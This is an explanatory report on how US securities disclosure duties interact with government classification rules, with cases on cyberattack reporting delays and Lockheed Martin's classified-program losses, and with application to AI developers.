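# National security secrecy and corporate disclosure duties in AI projects

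## What companies must tell investors and what the state may keep secret

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what matters to the value of those shares. If it also does secret work for the US government, it must not say what that work is. Many companies have both duties, including defense contractors, which have had them for decades, and telephone companies that help intelligence agencies. The combination reached artificial intelligence in 2026, when SpaceX, the rocket maker that also develops AI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed prospectuses for selling shares. If the government classifies part of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), what shareholders, directors and the public can learn about it will depend on two sets of rules written by different people for different purposes.

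The securities rules date from the Depression, when Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 to govern the first sale of securities and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to govern later trading. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both acts. A House committee wrote at the time that dishonest market practices "thrive upon mystery and secrecy". The rules on government secrets rest mainly on an executive order, a president's binding instruction to the executive branch.

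### What a company files

A company that has sold securities to the public, or is registering to do so, is an issuer. Before its first public sale, it files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for buyers. Once public, it files an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports a year (Form 10-Q). It also files a current report (Form 8-K), in most cases within four business days, after certain events such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a director's resignation.

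An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K governs most of what these documents contain, apart from the financial statements. It applies to both registration statements and periodic reports, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains, and covers topics from the description of the business to executive pay. Item 303 requires managers to describe, in a section called management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), known trends or uncertainties that have affected revenue or income or are reasonably likely to. Item 105 governs risk factors, the passages that warn investors of things that could harm the company. Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, says Item 105 is meant to draw out the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and complains that these passages have grown much longer and more complex.

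In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. Quarterly reporting would remain the default, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). On September 1, Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) described considerable opposition but a wide expectation that the SEC would adopt the proposal soon. A company that chose the semiannual schedule would have to describe known trends every six months rather than every three. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that current reports and executives' certifications would continue as before.

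Those certifications come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign a statement with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no false statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's accounting controls and its disclosure controls, which are the procedures for getting information to the people who decide what to publish. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime.

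### Which facts are material

Most of these duties cover only material information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The Supreme Court set the test in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a case about a shareholder vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court also described this as a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

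That works well for a fact whose effect is certain, but it is harder to apply to something that may never happen, which was the problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 its officers discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering, and during 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply in the meantime sued. The trial court sided with the company, holding that merger talks were not material until they were reasonably certain to end in an agreement in principle.

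The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that cutoff. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the probability that the event will occur, weighed against its magnitude for the company as a whole. For a merger, evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and talks between the principals, and evidence of magnitude includes the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

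Suppose a company worth $2 billion learns that a government customer may cancel a contract, which would reduce the company's value by $600 million. If the chance of cancellation is 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.10 × $600 million = $60 million, or 3 percent of the company's value. The company also has an 80 percent chance of losing a $5 million dispute with a supplier, for an expected loss of $4 million, or 0.2 percent. The cancellation is more likely to be material, even though it is much less likely to happen. Expected loss is only a guide, though. The justices gave no cut-off figure and objected to any test that makes one fact decisive in every case, and an investor might reasonably worry more about a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 percent than the average of 3 percent suggests.

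The passage in *Basic* most relevant to secrecy distinguishes a fact's materiality, meaning whether an investor would care about it, from the company's duty to reveal it. Defenders of the agreement-in-principle rule had argued that merger talks need confidentiality, and the Court called this argument "simply inapposite to the definition of materiality." The case involved only commercial secrecy, but the reasoning extends easily to government secrets. If it does apply to them, classifying a document cannot make its contents unimportant to investors and could only affect the duty to disclose them.

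The SEC is now reconsidering how far that duty should go, having announced a review of all of Regulation S-K in January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *SEC proposes comprehensive reform of Regulation S-K* (2026), the aim is to focus the rules on what a reasonable investor would consider important, because the current ones bring in much immaterial detail. Such a reform would keep the materiality test, but a shorter list of required items could leave more material facts that no rule requires a company to publish.

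### Silence and half-truths

SEC chairman Paul Atkins wrote in his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that public companies have an obligation to provide information material to investors. This fairly describes the law's purpose, but it overstates what shareholders can enforce in court.

The SEC's main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5. Part (b) forbids an issuer to make an untrue statement of a material fact, or to omit a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. Both the SEC and investors can sue under it. Investors must show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, and that they relied on the deception. *Basic* made reliance much easier to show, because courts now presume that anyone who trades at the market price relies on that price not being distorted by fraud.

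For years federal appeals courts disagreed about how to treat a company that breaks a disclosure rule by saying nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the dispute in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. et al. v. Moab Partners, L. P., et al* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content near 3 percent. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulfur cap of 0.5 percent, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41 percent. Moab Partners, an investor, sued. The appeals court in New York let the suit go ahead, reasoning that Macquarie had left out a known trend that Item 303 required it to describe.

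The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", so a court must first find a statement and then ask whether the missing fact made it misleading. A half-truth breaches the rule, but a pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject, does not, even if the company had a duty to speak. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

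Moab, backed by the US government, argued plausibly that investors know an MD&A must cover all known trends, so they will take an omission to mean that no such trend exists. The Court answered that this reasoning would turn every omission into a half-truth and make the words "statements made" meaningless. Moab also warned that companies would gain broad immunity for hiding what the law obliges them to reveal. The Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still punish any breach of its own rules. That is true, but it leaves the policing of pure omissions in quarterly reports to an agency with limited staff and its own priorities. The justices left some questions open, including how to tell when a statement is a half-truth and whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 might cover pure omissions.

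Liability for a registration statement is stricter. Section 11 of the 1933 act covers false statements, half-truths, and the omission of a material fact that the rules require in the document. Buyers need not prove intent to deceive. The issuer has almost no defense except that the buyer already knew the truth or that the loss had another cause. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The table assumes throughout that the fact is material.

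| What the company does | Investor suit under Rule 10b-5(b) | Investor suit over a registration statement (Section 11) | SEC action |
|---|---|---|---|
| States something false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stays silent on something a rule requires | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stays silent on something no rule requires | No | No | No |

Once a company with a secret has gone public, its safest course against shareholder suits is to say nothing about the secret, and courts generally treat "no comment" as silence. Every reassuring sentence adds risk, and a warning can too. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that a company may mislead investors by writing that some harm "could" occur when it already has. In a prospectus, however, silence on a required item is grounds for a suit.

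### What the government may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009, governs classified information and is still in force. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reproduces its text. In its August 2026 *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, described the order as the source of the current rules. A federal appeals panel on classification was deciding cases under it that same month. A March 2025 order required agencies to check whether they classify too much, and the nuclear regulator, the NRC (2025), reported on its own policies that June, but the 2009 order stayed in place.

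Under the order, information can be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or […] under the control of" the government. It must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must conclude that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is damage, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage.

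The categories are broad and include cryptology, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. For a private company, the main limit is the condition about ownership, production and control. Work that a contractor does under a government contract is plainly "produced for" the government. The order defines control more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. Whether the government could classify an AI laboratory's own research depends largely on this condition, and research that a company does with its own money, staff and data does not obviously meet it.

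Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorize can classify information for the first time. Company employees cannot, but they routinely put classification markings on documents because anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry over its markings. If a contractor's employee produces something new that seems to need classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

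The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Shareholders can make little use of this rule, because the order invites challenges from authorized holders, who can already see the material. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document and can appeal to the panel, but documents can stay secret for decades. ISOO reported that a telegram from 1963 was among three documents the panel kept wholly secret in 2026. New classifications ordinarily last ten years, and officials can set terms of up to 25, while investors expect news every quarter. Information stays classified even after a leak, so a company may be unable to confirm a press report that its shareholders have already read.

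### Who may see it

Under the 2009 order, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The last requires the executive branch to determine that the person needs specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Owning shares is not a government function, and supervising a company on behalf of its owners is not one on its face either.

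Special access programs restrict classified information to even fewer people. They protect a specific class of information with safeguards beyond the usual ones for its classification level, and only a few senior officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, can create one. Each program generally keeps a list of the people admitted to it, so a colleague with a Top Secret clearance in the next office may know nothing about it. The government acknowledges some of these programs but classifies the existence of others. A company's disclosure controls assume that employees can get bad news to the executives who certify its reports, but such a program can prevent them from sharing it even with the colleagues they sit beside.

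Congress has never made every disclosure of classified information a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information relating to the national defense, and a 1951 statute covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Violating either carries up to ten years in prison. The SEC has its own rules for filings that touch classified material, but they do not change what investors would want to know. For example, an intelligence agency might privately tell a listed company that it will cancel a classified code-breaking system that brings in a third of the company's revenue. The company would owe investors that information in its next quarterly report, but its chief financial officer would commit a crime by revealing it.

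## The securities rules for classified information

The chief financial officer in that example has a lawful option. Two SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings, even if other disclosure rules would require it. A 1977 statute also lets the government excuse a company from ordinary bookkeeping requirements, and a 2023 rule lets the attorney general postpone disclosure of a cyberattack. All four provisions are narrower than they sound, and none permits a company to make false statements to investors.

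### Leaving classified information out of a filing

Under Rule 171, made under the 1933 act, no registration statement, prospectus or other document used to sell securities may contain information that an agency has classified under an executive order. The rule appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*. It applies "any requirement to the contrary notwithstanding", so it overrides Form S-1 and Regulation S-K. Rule 0-6, which has the same title, applies the same ban under the 1934 act to annual and quarterly reports, proxy statements (the documents that shareholders receive before a vote) and anything else a company files with the SEC or a stock exchange. The wording of both rules dates from May 1968.

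Before filing, a company that has classified information to leave out must send the material to the agency responsible. The agency replies in writing that the information is classified, or that it has not yet decided, and the company files that statement in place of the information. If the agency keeps a document secret but allows the company to publish something about the same subject, it confirms that in writing too, and the company passes the confirmation to the SEC. The company may rely on either kind of statement.

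The code-breaking company from that example drafts a sentence about the cancellation and sends it securely to the intelligence agency, which replies that the sentence is classified. The company then omits the sentence from its quarterly report and includes the agency's statement. Investors learn that something has been withheld, and perhaps which agency wants it withheld, but they cannot tell whether the secret is a lost contract or a new one. They learn the size of the loss some months later, when the company reports that revenue has fallen by a third.

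The procedure works badly for the most secret programs. If a program's existence is classified, filing a statement that the company has omitted information could reveal the program, but the rules offer no alternative. The securities rules also set no deadline for the agency and give the company no extra time. The agency can take up to 30 days to rule on a contractor's new material, while a current report is due within four business days. The company can file on time if the agency quickly states in writing that the matter is awaiting a decision, but it cannot make the agency do so.

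Nobody in this procedure checks whether the agency was right to classify the information. The SEC receives the agency's statement and has no power under these rules to question it. Its only independent role is to protect information it already holds while an agency decides whether to classify it. The agency is often also the customer, and may want to keep a failing or overpriced program out of the news. An investor who reads the agency's statement cannot tell whether officials have broken the 2009 order's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment.

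Both rules cover only information classified under an executive order. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret, and a different statute lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. Neither kind of secret fits the wording of the rules unless an agency has also classified it under the executive order. A company would still leave it out of its filings, since publishing it can be a crime, but could not claim the right the rules give to rely on an agency's statement. A company that keeps quiet because an official asked it to, with no written order, has an even weaker basis for claiming that right. AI laboratories were in roughly that position in 2026 with the encryption weaknesses they had found.

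#### What contractors do in practice

Agency statements of this kind seem to be very rare in public filings. Defense contractors mostly leave out the classified details instead. They include classified programs in division totals, and many warn in their risk factors that investors will have less insight into this work than into the rest of the business. Lockheed Martin has reported the amounts of large losses on classified programs without saying what the programs were for.

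Whether this satisfies the rules depends on what the company leaves out. If the totals and general descriptions meet every requirement of the form, the company has omitted nothing required and needs no statement from anyone. But Item 303 requires the code-breaking company to describe the coming loss of revenue, and a general warning about classified work does not do that. On a strict reading, it needs the agency's statement. A company that leaves such a fact out may never face a challenge, though, because most of the people who could recognize the omission are not allowed to talk about it.

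#### Whether the rules defeat a fraud claim

No appeals court appears to have settled how Rules 171 and 0-6 affect a fraud suit, so the answer has to come from the text of the rules and the statutes. The rules do not mention liability, but the 1933 and 1934 acts each contain a general clause that protects anyone who acts, or fails to act, in good faith and in conformity with an SEC rule. A company that asked the relevant agency, received a written answer and filed it should therefore have a strong defense for the omission. A company that relied on its own judgment instead would find it harder to claim conformity, because the rules required it to ask.

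This defense is most useful in a Section 11 suit over a prospectus, because Rule 171 removes the requirement to include the classified fact. For quarterly and annual reports, the defense has mattered less since *Macquarie* and now mainly protects the company from the SEC.

A company probably has less protection when it tells a half-truth. Suppose the code-breaking company also writes that it expects revenue from its intelligence customers to hold steady. It could argue that only a classified fact would have corrected this sentence, and that Rule 0-6 barred it from disclosing that fact. But the rule did not require it to make a forecast, and it could have deleted the sentence without revealing a secret. A court would probably hold the company responsible for what it chose to say, provided investors could prove their case without the classified evidence.

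### The exemption from bookkeeping duties

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after several hundred American companies admitted to questionable payments. Many of the payments were bribes to foreign officials, which the companies had hidden in their accounts. The law added bookkeeping duties to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under section 13(b)(2), a public company must keep books that accurately reflect its transactions "in reasonable detail". It must also maintain accounting controls so that employees spend money only with management's authorization, record what they spend, and regularly compare recorded assets with those that exist.

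Accurate accounts can be a problem for an intelligence agency that works through private companies, since clerks and auditors will see who paid for what. The same act therefore made an exception in section 13(b)(3), which removes any duty or liability under section 13(b)(2) for actions taken in cooperation with the head of an agency responsible for national security. The exception applies only if the agency head has issued a "specific, written directive" under presidential authority. The directive must set out the facts to which it applies, and it lapses after one year unless the agency head renews it in writing.

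The agency head must keep a complete file of these directives. Every October 1, they must also send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the matters covered by any directive in force during the previous year. Section 13(b)(3) does not entitle the committees to the directives themselves. It also does not require anyone to tell the SEC, the company's auditor or its shareholders, or to report to the SEC's oversight committees, which would be better placed to judge the effect on investors.

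#### The 2006 memorandum

The exception attracted little attention until May 5, 2006, when President George W. Bush signed the short White House memorandum *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). It assigned the president's function under section 13(b)(3)(A) to the director of national intelligence, then John Negroponte, who was to consult other agency heads as appropriate. The government published the memorandum a week later in the Federal Register, its daily journal, and it still appears beneath the statute in the U.S. Code.

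*Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, a BusinessWeek article (Kopecki, 2006), brought the delegation to wider public attention on May 23. It reported that Bush had given Negroponte broad authority to excuse listed companies from their "usual accounting and securities-disclosure obligations". Officials told the magazine that they believed no president had delegated the power before.

The accounting part of that description is right, but the part about securities disclosure does not match the statute. A directive removes duties and liability only under "paragraph (2)", which contains the rules on books and controls and a later duty to help pay for the oversight of auditors. It does not affect section 13(a), which requires annual and quarterly reports. The ban on securities fraud, Section 11 and the certifications that executives must sign also still apply. The article's headline and opening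 were misleading, but Kopecki listed the correct duties further down. Six days earlier, Salon's *Secrets or lies, and maybe both* (2006) had come closer to the statute by describing the power as relief from record-keeping. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Section 404* (2006), from a securities lawyers' blog, also described it as covering books, records and internal controls.

The headline was also imprecise about who excuses the company. Under the statute, an agency head issues the directive, and the president authorizes agency heads to do so. The memorandum gave Negroponte the power to authorize. He could perhaps have authorized himself too, since he ran an agency, but the memorandum did not give him a general power to excuse companies.

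Even so, BusinessWeek had reason to worry about investors, because a company prepares its financial statements from its books. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, imagined a contractor using the exemption to hide the cost of a plant in Iraq. If the plant cost $200 million, a contractor with a directive might record the spending under a vague label such as "overseas construction". The ledger would be less informative than the law normally requires, but the balance sheet could still show the right totals for property and cash. If the contractor left the $200 million out of its books, its balance sheet would show cash that it no longer had. The directive would excuse the false ledger but not the false balance sheet, and investors who relied on that balance sheet could sue.

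William McLucas, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, told Kopecki that such secrecy might tempt companies "to play fast and loose with their numbers". This seems a better criticism than the claim about disclosure. Accounting controls exist partly to catch executives who hide bad results, and an executive could hide losses unrelated to national security in a secret account that the auditors may not examine. The requirement that each directive state specific facts limits this risk, but only if somebody compares the directive with the accounts.

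The exemption also has a gap. In 1988 Congress banned knowingly falsifying a company's books or circumventing its controls, and attached criminal penalties. It put this ban in paragraph (5) and did not extend the exemption to it. An executive who kept false books under a directive would argue that paragraph (5) punishes only breaches of duties that still apply. That reading is sensible, though not explicit in the text, and the Justice Department would probably not want to prosecute someone for following the government's written instructions.

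#### Whether anyone has used it

No company is publicly known to have used the exemption. The White House refused to tell BusinessWeek whether any president had ever invoked it, and a spokeswoman said that nothing specific had prompted the memorandum. *Section 404* questions this and argues that a president would be unlikely to sign such a document unless at least one company needed the relief.

Suspicion fell on the telephone companies. On May 11, the day before the memorandum appeared in the Federal Register, USA Today reported that three of them had given the National Security Agency millions of customers' calling records. Salon suggested that Negroponte could now let such companies keep the agency's payments off their books. Communications Daily's *Schakowsky Asks Negroponte To Explain Waiver Shielding Corporations* (2006) reported that Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to Negroponte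 in June to ask how his office had used the power or would use it, and whether he could issue directives to obtain phone records without customers' consent. She asked for answers by June 22, and no public reply is known.

Her last question has a fairly clear answer in the statute. A directive can excuse a company from recording a transaction properly, but it gives the government no power to demand customers' records and does not make it lawful for a company to hand them over. At most, it could have helped conceal an arrangement that needed some other legal basis.

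One trace of possible use appears in the log of Freedom of Information Act requests kept by the director's office, ODNI. A request received on October 2, 2006, sought waivers or other correspondence from Negroponte or his delegates "in reliance on the enclosed Federal Register entry". The log does not identify the entry, but it was most likely the May memorandum. The office closed the request in August 2007 with the code DIF, which probably stands for "denied in full". Other requests have the code NRL, which probably means that the office located no records. If both guesses are right, the office either had something to withhold or declined to say whether it did. That is weak evidence that a directive existed, because the request also covered ordinary correspondence.

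### Delaying the news of a cyberattack

In July 2023 the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Guidelines on National Security Exception for SEC Required Disclosure* (2024) gives the deadline as four days after the company determines that the incident is material (the rule counts business days). The company may not unreasonably delay this determination.

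Paragraph (c) of the item allows a delay if the attorney general determines that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The attorney general can postpone the report by up to 30 days from its due date, and then by up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the attorney general can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond these 120 days requires an order from the SEC.

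This power covers a much broader range of subjects than Rules 171 and 0-6 because the information does not have to be classified. The Justice Department says a company seeking a delay must contact the FBI immediately, either directly or through another agency. According to the law-firm note *Cyber Incident Reporting Guidance*, the department published its guidelines on December 12, 2023, a day after the FBI issued its own instructions. The legal test concerns the danger of publishing the news rather than the severity of the attack, so a devastating attack might not qualify, but even a modest one might if the news would alert other criminals to a flaw that nobody has yet fixed.

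#### AT&T's report of July 2024

AT&T was apparently the first company to use this provision publicly. According to its report, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, the company learned on April 19, 2024, that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. The theft from an AT&T workspace on another company's cloud platform continued until April 25. The hackers took records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers from May through October 2022, and from one day in January 2023. The files did not include names or the content of calls or texts, but they listed which numbers had been in contact, how often, and for how long in total. Some also identified the cell sites involved, which can reveal roughly where a phone was.

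The Justice Department approved a delay on May 9 and again on June 5. AT&T filed its report on July 12, 84 days after it first learned of the claim. Board Cybersecurity's text does not say when AT&T decided that the theft was material, but the other dates allow a good estimate. If both delays ran for the full 30 days and AT&T filed on the last day allowed, the original deadline was May 13, and AT&T made the decision four business days earlier, on about May 7. On this estimate, AT&T took 18 days to decide, had six days to file, and then waited 60 days with the government's permission.

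The case provides little evidence of what such a delay costs investors. AT&T reported that the theft had not materially affected its operations and was not reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. That is odd in a report on a "material" incident, although an incident can matter to investors for other reasons, such as damage to a company's reputation. The delay arguably harmed AT&T's customers more, since for most of those 12 weeks they did not know that someone had copied their calling records. Senator Charles Grassley later quoted the sentence about the delay in a letter to the Justice Department about the breach.

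#### F5 and the limits of the delay

The network equipment maker F5 (2025) reported in October 2025 that the Justice Department had approved a delay in disclosing a breach. The approval came on September 12, and F5 disclosed the breach publicly on October 15, about two months after the August incident. These dates fit a single 30-day delay from an original deadline of September 15, which would mean that F5 judged the incident material on about September 9. Later in October, the company warned that some customers might delay deals because of the breach. Its share price fell about 11 percent, from $290.41 to $258.76, according to KSF, a law firm seeking clients among the shareholders. At least one shareholder has sued.

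Another such firm, Hagens Berman, questioned when F5 decided that the incident was material and whether it told investors in time. The government's approval of the delay does not settle this, because the attorney general can postpone a required report but cannot excuse a company for taking too long to decide that the report is required. The delay also applies only to the report under Item 1.05, so investors can still sue over a half-truth if a company praises its security in a quarterly report or a speech to analysts while it waits.

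#### Attempts to repeal the rule

Item 1.05 has had opponents from the start. LexBlog reported that a resolution to overturn it, introduced in Congress in November 2023, failed to pass. In May 2025 five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the item (Breyer 2025, *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure*). The same groups tried again in April 2026 as part of the SEC's review of Regulation S-K, but said they would also accept a much narrower rule (Gharia 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for the same changes for foreign companies that report to the SEC. The item still appeared to be in force on December 1, 2026, when Equibles, a financial data firm, published *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*,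 a study of the filings made under it.

Repeal would probably produce more secrecy than the delay provision does. It would remove the attorney general's power to postpone disclosure, but also the duty being postponed and the 120-day limit on postponing it. A company that wanted to keep an attack quiet could often say nothing until its next periodic report, without asking the FBI or anyone else.

If someone stole the weights of a listed AI developer's model (the numbers that make up the trained model), the theft would be a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05, and the attorney general could postpone the report. Item 1.05 would not apply if the company discovered that its own model had a dangerous ability, because nobody would have broken into its systems. The company would then have to rely on the general rules, and on Rules 171 and 0-6 if an agency classified the discovery.

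### The provisions compared

The provisions differ most in who learns that a company has used them.

| | Rules 171 and 0-6 | Section 13(b)(3) | Item 1.05(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may do | Leave classified information out of filings | Depart from the rules on accurate books and accounting controls | Report a material cyberattack late |
| Who decides | The agency responsible for the information | The head of a national security agency, with authority from the president or, since 2006, the director of national intelligence | The attorney general, or the SEC after 120 days |
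| In what form | Written statement that the information is classified or awaiting a decision | Specific written directive that sets out the facts | Written notice to the SEC |
| For how long | No limit in the rules | One year, renewable in writing | Up to 30 days, then 30 more, then 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security |
| Who learns of it | The SEC, and investors if the agency's statement is public | The House and Senate intelligence committees, through a yearly summary | The SEC at the time, and the public once the company reports the attack |

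## Lockheed Martin's losses on classified programs

By the middle of 2026, Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, had lost about $3.3 billion on two military programs that it is not allowed to name. Shareholders learned little about why the costs had so far exceeded the contract price. Some have sued, and their suits will test how well investors can enforce disclosure rules when much of the evidence is secret.

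### What contractors may say about secret work

A contractor needs permission for much of what it says about military work, even when the information is unclassified. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts, DFARS 252.204-7000, bars it from releasing unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval. The main exception is for information already public. The contractor must submit a request at least ten business days before the planned release, identifying the information, the medium and the purpose. A classified contract also comes with a security form, the DD 254, which specifies where to send proposed public statements for review.

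The Pentagon's security rules have traditionally exempted a few facts from this review. A contractor can announce that it has won a contract, along with the contract's type and value, unless the agency objects or the value would itself reveal sensitive information, such as the scale of a research effort. Losses are not among the exempt facts, but a dollar figure without a program name reveals very little about a weapon, and no agency is publicly known to have stopped a contractor from reporting one.

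The reviewers look for secrets and have no duty to consider whether a sentence would mislead an investor. Their approval also does not count as the written statement that Rules 171 and 0-6 require, so a contractor that omits a required fact cannot rely on that approval as it could on the statement.

Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber, and Kratos, a smaller company that makes military drones, have both warned shareholders in a standard risk factor that they can give few details about their classified programs, the programs' risks or disputes over them. The warning is accurate, but a company can print it unchanged in good years and bad ones, so investors can't learn from it how any program is going.

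No SEC form requires a separate figure for classified revenue, and contractors differ in how much they disclose voluntarily. Northrop Grumman's executives have told analysts that classified work, which the company calls "restricted", brings in more than a quarter of sales. Lockheed Martin divides its sales by business segment, contract type, customer and region, but not by secrecy. An upper limit can still be calculated for Aeronautics, the segment that builds aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the F-35 fighter brought in 27 percent of the company's $75.0 billion of sales and 67 percent of the segment's. Aeronautics therefore sold about $30 billion, including roughly $10 billion from work other than the F-35. That $10 billion covers the F-16, the C-130 and the F-22 as well as all the classified aircraft work.

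Even an exact figure would not reveal much about risk, which depends heavily on who pays when costs rise.

### How a fixed-price contract produces a sudden loss

Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee, so an overrun mostly costs the contractor some of its fee. Under a firm fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for the whole overrun. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the two sides share overruns up to a ceiling price, and the contractor pays for everything above it. Fixed prices are reasonable for the five-hundredth aircraft of a familiar type but much riskier for a design nobody has built before.

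Contractors usually book sales and profit as the work proceeds, measuring progress by the share of the expected total cost already spent. Suppose a contract has a fixed price of $1,000 million and an expected cost of $950 million. The contractor has spent $380 million, or 40 percent of the expected cost, so it has booked 40 percent of the expected $50 million profit. Its engineers then discover that the job will cost $1,300 million.

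| $ million | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected total cost | 950 | 1,300 |
| Expected final result | 50 profit | 300 loss |
| Spent so far | 380 | 380 |
| Share of work complete | 40% | 29% |
| Sales booked to date | 400 | 292 |
| Result booked to date | 20 profit | 300 loss |

The contractor books profits gradually, but accounting rules require it to book the entire expected loss at once. Its result to date changes from a $20 million profit to a $300 million loss, so it takes a $320 million charge in a single quarter. About $108 million of this reverses sales it booked too early, and the other $212 million is a provision for losses on work it has not yet done. The contractor has not yet spent most of the money when it announces the charge.

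Lockheed Martin calls an expected loss on a contract a reach-forward loss. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter ending June 28, says the company records the loss in the period in which it "is evident". Deciding when that is takes a lot of judgment. While the expected cost is below the contract price, an increase only reduces a small profit, but once the cost passes the price, the company must record every further dollar as a loss immediately. A manager who believes, or wants to believe, that engineers will fix a problem cheaply can put off a very large charge for several quarters without recording a false invoice.

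### The losses from 2021 to 2025

Lockheed reported the first of the large charges in July 2021, a $225 million loss on a classified aircraft project. Government Executive's *Lockheed Loses $225M on Secret Project, Lowers F-35 Production Forecast* described how executives defended the project without being able to say what it was. Ken Possenriede, then the chief financial officer, told investors there was "still a very strong business case" and predicted that the development contract would lead to production. He also said Lockheed's classified business was growing faster than the rest of its business. Outsiders could only guess whether the project was a hypersonic spy plane, the Air Force's next fighter or something else.

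*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Khan, 2025) lists the next three announcements and the fall in the share price on each day. Muhammad Khan, a shareholder, sued Lockheed in July 2025. The July 2025 losses in the table come from Lockheed's own filing.

| Announcement | Losses on classified programs | Losses on other programs | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
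| October 22, 2024 | $80 million (aircraft) | A loss in the helicopter and naval systems segment | Down 6.1% to $576.98 |
| January 28, 2025 | About $1.7 billion (aircraft and missiles) | | Down 9.2% to $457.45 |
| July 22, 2025 | $950 million (aircraft) | $570 million (Canadian helicopters) and $95 million (Turkish helicopters) | Down 10.8% to $410.74 |

Some accounts of these losses get the amounts wrong. Khan attributed the July charge of $1.6 billion to losses "on classified programs", but then listed the two helicopter programs as part of it. In Lockheed's filing, the three losses total $1,615 million, with 59 percent from the classified program. Khan also divided the January losses into $555 million for aircraft and $1.3 billion for missiles, which add up to more than the $1.7 billion total. The $555 million is probably the aircraft loss for all of 2024, which would put the fourth-quarter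 aircraft loss at about $400 million. Lockheed Martin (2026) confirmed the $1.7 billion total for that quarter in its results for the following year, and put the cost after tax at $1.3 billion, or $5.45 a share.

The 2021 loss was probably on the same aircraft program as the later ones. The charges of $225 million, $555 million and $950 million add up to $1.73 billion, close to Lockheed's cumulative loss of about $1.8 billion on that program. Breaking Defense (2025) also noted that the program behind the July charge had caused earlier charges.

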